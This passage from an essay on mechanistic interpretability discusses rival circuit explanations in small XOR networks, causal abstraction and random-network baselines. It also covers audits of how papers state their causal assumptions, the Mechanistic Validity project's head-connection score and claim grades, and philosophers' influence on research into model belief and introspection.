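As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring simpler explanations did not single one out.

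The circuit counts threaten the mechanist account less than they seem to. A circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs with the rest of the network removed, which doesn't show that the intact network relies on it, so many of the 85 circuits may be only how-possibly accounts. The replacement tests are harder to dismiss because they intervene on the working network and still could not distinguish between two algorithms.

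Researchers have also encountered the problem outside such exhaustive searches. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem about what counts as a part. An autoencoder may divide a model's activity into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that these features are not the only way to decompose that activity.

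The replacement tests come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The description is correct if interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the system have matching effects. Researchers choose the mapping between the two, and a sufficiently flexible mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself, producing a match even when the network does not implement the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a study by Sutter and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, as evidence that these methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A perfect match is therefore informative only if the mapping is restricted, and researchers need independent reasons for the restrictions.

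### Whether there is one right explanation

One response is to reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) do in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that biological mechanisms have nested levels, none of which is the only real one. Controlling a model's outputs may require a different decomposition from detecting deception. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

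This answers the problem with sparse autoencoders well, because broad and narrow features can both be real, just as organs and cells are. It answers Méloux and colleagues less convincingly, because they held the purpose and type of explanation fixed. Their two XOR algorithms describe the same network at the same level but with different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It would matter if the explanations led to different predictions for untested inputs, because safety researchers most need predictions there.

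Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a single target. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they set four conditions for a valid explanation:

- it concerns the model itself, not the larger software system around it;
- it refers to real entities inside the model;
- it traces a continuous causal chain, step by step;
- it makes predictions that could turn out false.

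They also distinguish matching a model's outputs from matching its internal activity at each layer, and they call an explanation faithful only if it does the latter.

The case for a single ideal explanation adapts an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer is unlikely to succeed by luck. This is a reason to believe a successful explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, since the XOR results show that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Requiring a closer match to the network's activity would rule out some of them, but it would also make the explanation more like a copy of the network, which would be no easier to understand than the original.

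To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three the most important. Simplicity can mean positing fewer entities or having a shorter description. Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

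log P(data | explanation) − complexity

The explanation cannot be changed to fit the data better without adding at least as much complexity. The prediction about repeating "Mary" is a small example of fruitfulness. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does poorly on unification, since most studies explain one task at a time and include little about how circuits relate to each other.

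The virtues can settle some disputes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of by how few features are active, prevented unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size. But *Dead Salmons* replies that the virtues can't settle every dispute, because two explanations can be mirror images, equally simple and equally accurate.

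That paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Methods for interpreting AI can produce similar false findings. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network, and twenty versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% significance level.

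A comparison with random networks can expose a spurious finding, but it can't choose between two explanations that both beat the random baseline. For that, *Dead Salmons* treats an explanation e as a device for answering questions q about the network, such as what would happen if a neuron had a different value. Its error is the average mismatch between its answers and the network's:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer)

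D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. When several candidates answer every question perfectly, asking fewer questions can never reduce their number, but adding a well-chosen intervention might. If rivals remain, researchers should report all of them. Researchers can adopt this proposal without settling whether a true decomposition exists, because those who believe in one still need evidence that singles it out, and pluralists still need to know which explanations serve a given purpose.

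### What small networks can show

A few XOR networks are enough to refute the claim that the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation. But the counts of competing explanations come from simple tasks and networks without attention heads, so they cannot show how many a typical explanation of a large model has.

The experiments also show opposing trends. Adding neurons increased the number of explanations, but training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced it, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have vastly more components and vastly more tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. The problem therefore did not disappear at moderate size, though this network was still far simpler than a language model.

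The evidence from language models themselves is indirect. Backup heads and self-repair show that more than one route can produce the same output, which makes rival circuits likely. But these circuits may have more in common than their components suggest. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can likewise learn different individual features that cover the same broader region of activity. If such results hold up, researchers may be able to establish which algorithm a large model uses even where they cannot single out one set of parts.

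## Audits and the record of influence

Results from circuit research depend on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated, such as what it takes to disable an attention head. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether researchers state them. They took their standard from econometrics. Economists expect anyone who claims that a policy caused an outcome to list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data would support the claim.

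Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching. The circuit must include every route by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the score must reflect the behaviour that researchers want to explain. The second assumption fails in the patching illusion that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a related problem using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a chatbot refuses some harmful requests. On the lowest rung, researchers find activations that predict whether it will refuse. On the middle rung, they change those activations and the rate of refusal changes. On the top rung, they claim that if the activations had been different, the model would have refused a particular request that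 it answered. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe correlations in causal language.

### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to predict a property from a model's activations). A single coder answered four questions about each paper.

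| Question | Answers for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | Two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight only implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them |
| Did the researchers test an assumption? | None ran a full test, three ran a partial check, and seven did neither |
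| Do the researchers treat a validation score as causal support? | Five did, three partly did, and two did not |

The last question is about measures such as faithfulness, which support a claim about the intact model only under further assumptions. Both papers that distinguished validation scores from causal support were critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so they do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. In a follow-up, two coders reviewed 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Neither coder recorded a section on identification assumptions, but they could not have found one by reading an abstract, so this result adds nothing to the first audit. The number of papers that treated a validation score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

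The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging whether the researchers had disclosed their assumptions. That gives a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that researchers don't state assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the question was vague, or that abstracts are too short to include this information.

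The ten-paper audit drew on the main texts, but its description of the indirect-object research is unreliable. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They also record no test of any assumption, although Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test that bears directly on whether the circuit includes every route, and listed further checks they had omitted for lack of time. Lin and Liu are right that Wang and colleagues never set out their assumptions in one place, but the audit makes them look less careful than they were.

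Reading a paper also can't show whether its experiments work as described. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an evaluation system that runs researchers' code as well as examining what they wrote. In a trial on 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, the system found 51 issues that human reviewers had missed.

### Measuring organisation

A paper that only lists parts could satisfy Lin and Liu by stating all its assumptions, but it would still fall short of the new mechanists' standards. Mechanistic Validity, a website from 2026, comes closer to those standards. It sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits, drawn from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. Its overview and verdict pages do not identify who runs the project.

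The Mechanistic Validity project's page *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism to attention heads. On this view, researchers must show both that certain heads affect the output and that those heads are connected in the way they propose. The project offers a score for the second requirement.

Heads in a model like GPT-2 communicate through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers at each word position. Each head adds its output to the stream, and later heads read from it. Head A's output matrix, W_O, determines which directions in the stream A can write to. Head B's query matrix, W_Q, determines which directions B reads when it works out where to attend. The score for a connection from A to B is

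‖W_O^A W_Q^B‖_F / (‖W_O^A‖_F ‖W_Q^B‖_F)

The Frobenius norm, written ‖ ‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly A's output can affect B's queries. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices prevents a pair of heads from scoring highly just because their weights are large.

Suppose the stream has two numbers and each head has one dimension. Head A writes in the direction (3, 4), which has size 5. If B reads only the first number, its query matrix is (1, 0), which has size 1. The product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If B reads in the direction (4, −3) instead, the product is 12 − 12 = 0, and B reads nothing that A writes. If B reads in the direction (3, 4), the score is 25/25, or 1.

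The formula works as printed only if W_O has one row for each dimension of the head. Wang and colleagues, whose notation is similar to that of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), give it one column for each dimension instead, so anyone using their layout has to transpose W_O first.

Scores for real heads are harder to interpret than the score in the example. GPT-2 small's heads have 64 dimensions. If two of them used exactly the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, their score would be only 0.125. A score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the scores of other pairs of heads.

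The formula also covers only one way that heads communicate. It suits the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which runs through the name movers' queries. But Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate-token and induction heads influence the S-inhibition heads mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values, the information that a head copies from wherever it attends. Testing that link would require the value matrix instead of W_Q.

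Even a high score shows only that a connection exists in the weights. As Mechanistic Validity acknowledges, researchers still need experiments on activations to show that the model uses the connection on a given input. The project pairs the score with a test of activities, which checks whether each component performs the operation researchers attribute to it. A head that supposedly acts as an AND gate, for example, should be active only when both of its conditions hold.

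### Verdicts on 13 claims

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five grades, and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies them to 13 published claims. The verdicts are the project's own.

| Verdict | Main requirement | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Validated within scope | Researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction | How a small network does modular (clock-style) addition; how toy networks pack many features into overlapping directions |
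| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | None |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting random components does | The indirect-object circuit; circuits for comparing years and completing Python documentation; heads that continue ordered sequences; heads that suppress mistaken copying; facts stored in particular layers; a model of the board in a network trained on the game Othello |
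| Proposed | The claim is testable, but causal evidence is lacking | Sparse autoencoder features as units of computation; properties read from activations by probing; removable circuits for gender bias |

A claim's weakest area of evidence limits its grade. Specificity is one weakness in the evidence for the indirect-object circuit. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but the project finds no report of whether disabling its heads also damages unrelated abilities. If disabling them does, the heads may handle grammar in general. New mechanists ask, for a similar reason, whether a part belongs to the mechanism or is only a background condition that many activities need.

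The project also objects to labels that go beyond the evidence, such as "world model" for the Othello result. Craver made the same complaint about filler terms in neuroscience. Researchers described the Python circuit as "variable binding", meaning that it tracks which name belongs to which argument. A simpler account, in which the circuit copies from a fixed position, fits the same results. According to the project, nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish the two accounts.

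The individual grades are less reliable than the criteria behind them. *Verdicts* lists the year-comparison circuit and the copy-suppressing heads one grade higher than *Case Studies* does. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit says that the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads was "not directly patched", but Wang and colleagues did patch it. It also lists other sizes of GPT-2 as untested, although Wang and colleagues had reported a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium.

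In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues proposed a more open process in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform and turn what they learned into guidelines for auditors.

### Philosophers' influence on experiments

Audits measure how well researchers meet a standard, but not whether philosophers have influenced what researchers do. Williams and colleagues describe several cases in which they see such influence, but they were arguing that the field needs philosophy, so they had reason to choose successes.

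The first case concerns belief. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that classifiers of this kind did not generalise well. They also argued that information about truth counts as a belief only if the model uses it in ways that fit its content. According to Williams and colleagues, this criticism directly informed later research by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. They built new datasets to address the failures of generalisation, and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs appropriately. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a model's internal states can meet to varying degrees.

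The second case concerns introspection. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model has plenty of information about systems like itself, so it could give an accurate report without any access to its own internal states. He suggested experiments that would control for this, then worked on one with Felix Binder and other interpretability researchers. They counted a model as having privileged access if it predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

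Jack Lindsey at Anthropic drew on much of this research for a 2025 study in which he altered models' internal states and tested whether they could report the change. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in a 2026 reply that Lindsey's results establish only that models can detect that something has changed, not that they can identify what the new state is about.

In both cases, the researchers' experiments addressed problems that philosophers had raised. The comparison with a second model is a clear improvement whatever its result, because a model could give an accurate self-report from general knowledge rather than introspection. It is harder to show that the philosophers were necessary, since machine-learning researchers often test whether a classifier generalises and might have built the new datasets anyway.

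The third case is causal abstraction, the theory behind the replacement tests on small networks. Its developers cite philosophers of causation, including David Lewis and James Woodward. These citations are weaker evidence of influence, since they don't show that the researchers would have run different or worse experiments without the philosophy. Woodward's account of intervention also underlies Craver's mutual manipulability test, so causal abstraction and the new mechanists may agree because both draw on Woodward.

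The new mechanists play a small part in this record. The exchanges on belief and introspection come from the philosophy of mind. Where Williams and colleagues draw on the new mechanists, they mostly offer advice, such as making more use of behavioural experiments, because a model's pattern of errors in unusual cases can help reveal which algorithm it uses. Joshi and colleagues cite Machamer, Darden and Craver on what a mechanistic explanation is, but take their methods from causal inference. The connection score applies the new mechanists' ideas more directly, though offering a tool does not show that researchers have changed their practice.

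None of these cases compares research that used a philosophical framework with similar research that did not. A useful comparison would check whether the first kind produced findings that held up better in replications or predicted more about untested inputs.

### Whether researchers need philosophers

Williams and colleagues accept that scientists can contribute to philosophical questions about their own field, but argue that doing this well takes training and knowledge of the literature, without which they risk reinventing old ideas. Philosophers also don't have to build the experiments, so they may find it easier to question how interpretability researchers have framed a problem.

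The evidence is mixed on whether interpretability researchers need philosophers. Wang and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers, devised the completeness test themselves and reported that their own circuit failed its hardest version. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, one at the UK AI Security Institute and the other an independent researcher, wrote their own philosophical account of explanation for the field, but they relied heavily on existing philosophy of science. Their work suggests that researchers need to draw on the philosophical literature more than they need to collaborate with philosophers.

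Another objection is that philosophers theorise from the armchair and know too little about neural networks. Williams and colleagues grant that this is a fair worry about some philosophy, but reply that Levinstein and Herrmann, and Lederman and Mahowald, replicated interpretability studies before criticising them. Williams and colleagues also want philosophers to gain more technical knowledge, and suggest that laboratories host philosophers in residence.

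Williams and colleagues also respond to the objection that no special effort is needed because researchers already cite philosophers. They answer that the papers that do so are exceptions, and that most of the field has yet to absorb philosophers' insights. This supports their call for more collaboration, but it is also a concession that philosophers have had little effect on most interpretability research so far.
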